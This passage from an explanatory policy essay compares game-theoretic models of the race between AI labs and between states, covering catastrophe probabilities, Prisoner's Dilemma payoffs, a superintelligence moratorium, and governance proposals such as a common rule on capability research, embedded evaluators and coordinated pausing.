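The contest's share of the problem depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. Making the labs count the whole hazard first lowers the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. When a lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, every private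 reward for speed, including the prize, has three times as much influence on its choice.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research to the 0.06 per cent that the rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. A milder common rule, which could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, would also do better than one lab's restraint. The best such rule would lower the chance to 47 per cent. This fits Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as long as every lab takes the extra time.

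In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore make the race safer as well as protect incumbents' profits, and it would be hard to tell which of the two a company wanted. Gan's other remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its research added, so the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

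Gan expects that the White House Accord will not slow the race. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from getting ahead. Its audits might lead companies to spend more on safety. In Gan's model, if every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. Racing labs would partly offset the extra safety work by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. If a common rule also controlled speed, the chance would be 4 per cent. The model does not include the audits themselves. An auditor who could delay a dangerous AI system would slow its developer, but the Accord does not give auditors this power.

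Gan's numbers are illustrative, not a forecast of how long the race will last. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. When he starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share of the problem falls from 65 to 44 per cent. When the starting chance is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size. A rule that cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power would be close to a ban.

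### Whether rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it, so the model cannot show whether the threat of retaliation would keep labs to an agreement. Suppose each lab can choose only between the common rule's 0.06 per cent and racing at 50 per cent. Suppose also that a surviving lab is worth 1 without the prize and that the prize is worth 3. Gan's formulas then give the expected payoffs below.

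| | Both rivals keep to the rule | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab keeps to the rule** | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| **Lab races** | 2.24 | 0.48 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A lab that breaks the rule gains 0.65 as long as the others keep to it for the whole period, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. If the others noticed immediately and raced too, the lab would get about 0.48 and would have been better off keeping its promise. The threat of collapse would be strong because each lab would lose 70 per cent of its payoff. If the others took a year to notice, however, the lab might already have an advantage they could not overcome. Gan leaves detection and response times to a companion paper.

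Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for these responses, but it assumes only two firms, both of which can see exactly how far safety has advanced and know that pacing removes all risk. In experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, cooperation broke down when players did not know where the danger began. AI companies don't know where it begins either. A company could also claim that safety had advanced far enough to permit its next model, and its rival might be unable to disprove this.

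In both models, a company's promise is unreliable if its competitors cannot see what it is doing, and profit alone will not make companies slow down when they consider the danger small compared with the growth they would lose. In that case, better information does not help, and a government has to change the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh's results are more encouraging for voluntary agreements at intermediate levels of danger, but only if companies detect a breach quickly.

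### A moratorium between states

Even if American companies agreed to slow down, their government might not want them to while China kept going. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could still lead two rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every economically relevant field. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

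In the model, each state either races or pauses. A racing state is faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing eliminates this risk in a state's own system. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. The payoffs below are for two equally capable states with W = 1 and the model's lower level of technological uncertainty.

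| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| **5** | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| **10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When C is below about 1.6, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust. Above 8.9, each state does best to pause even if the other races. In the assurance game, a state at C = 2 should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 79 per cent likely to pause, but at C = 5, 20 per cent is enough.

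Unequal states can have a different problem. Suppose one state would have a 95 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice. It does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state still races if C is below 3.9, because racing is its only real chance of winning. An agreement therefore has to give the weaker state a share of the benefits as well as reassurance, which in the model means lowering W. For two equal states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8.

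Opponents of a moratorium say that a state that stops will give the lead to one that doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues reply that falling behind is a decisive reason to race only if a state fears it more than a catastrophe. They concede that self-interest may not be enough, because states might be unable to verify an agreement. A state that secretly continued development during a pause would gain the kind of hidden lead that undermines pacing between firms.

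The argument also depends on how dangerous each state thinks racing is. The model uses the same number for the risk of racing and the speed it brings, so no state can be both fast and nearly safe. If one of two equal states believes it can race just as fast with only a 1 per cent risk, the cost at which it would join a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to about 38. This is the most serious objection, because the governments most eager to race are likely to be those that think it is safe.

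The assumed benefits of pausing are generous too. If both states pause, one is still assumed to win eventually, with no risk and no penalty for the delay. If superintelligence remained dangerous however long states waited, a pause would be worth less than 0.50.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government now considers losing control bad enough to pass the threshold. The American and Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay a few months later suggest that both governments still gave more weight to falling behind.

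### What each proposal changes

The proposals differ in which part of the game they would change.

| Proposal | Payoffs | Visibility | Sanctions | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Pacing the Frontier" letter** | No change | Could lead to better tools for monitoring | None | Asks for an international effort |
| **Embedded evaluators** | No direct change | Better, if evaluators also report capabilities | None | Anthropic and OpenAI at first |
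| **Limits among democratic countries' companies** | Change only if enforceable | Depends on evaluators | Need government support | Leaves out China |
| **White House Accord** | No change to the reward for speed | Auditors, with no duty to publish | None | Six American companies |
| **Common rule on capability research** | Removes the advantage of speeding up | Requires measuring computing power | Needs legal penalties | Every frontier lab |
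| **Moratorium between states** | Depends on what states fear | Requires inspection | Not specified | At least the two leading states |

Embedded evaluators are the most useful step companies can take now. They don't require competitors to agree on a speed, and they would help a regulator enforce a limit later. The Accord's auditors could do some of the same work if they reported on internal capabilities to a common body. Neither measure would hold back a company that still gained from racing openly.

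A common rule needs a substantial penalty. In the example based on Gan's model, breaking the rule raises a lab's payoff by 41 per cent, so a fine would have to cancel at least that gain. A fixed fine that would ruin a small company might be too small to deter a large one. A regulator might do better to stop a company from releasing a model or to restrict its access to computing power, since either sanction could take effect before a breach produced a lasting lead.

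Restrictions on selling chips to China could serve as a sanction only if China could escape them by slowing down, as states could escape the ozone treaty's trade bans by meeting its limits. Amodei supports chip restrictions to preserve the democratic countries' lead, and restrictions kept for that purpose give China no reason to slow down. Offering chips in return for verified restraint would give it one, but would also help China catch up if the agreement failed. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium has a similar drawback for the leader, who waits while the rival closes the gap.

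Companies could also design an agreement so that none of them loses its position by admitting a danger. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance when they will pause. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal requirement. The third version removes much of the reason to hide a bad result, because a company that fails a test doesn't fall behind the others. But a struggling company could delay the leaders by submitting a dangerous model, so the auditor would have to choose which models to test. The third version also would not slow a company that refused to join.
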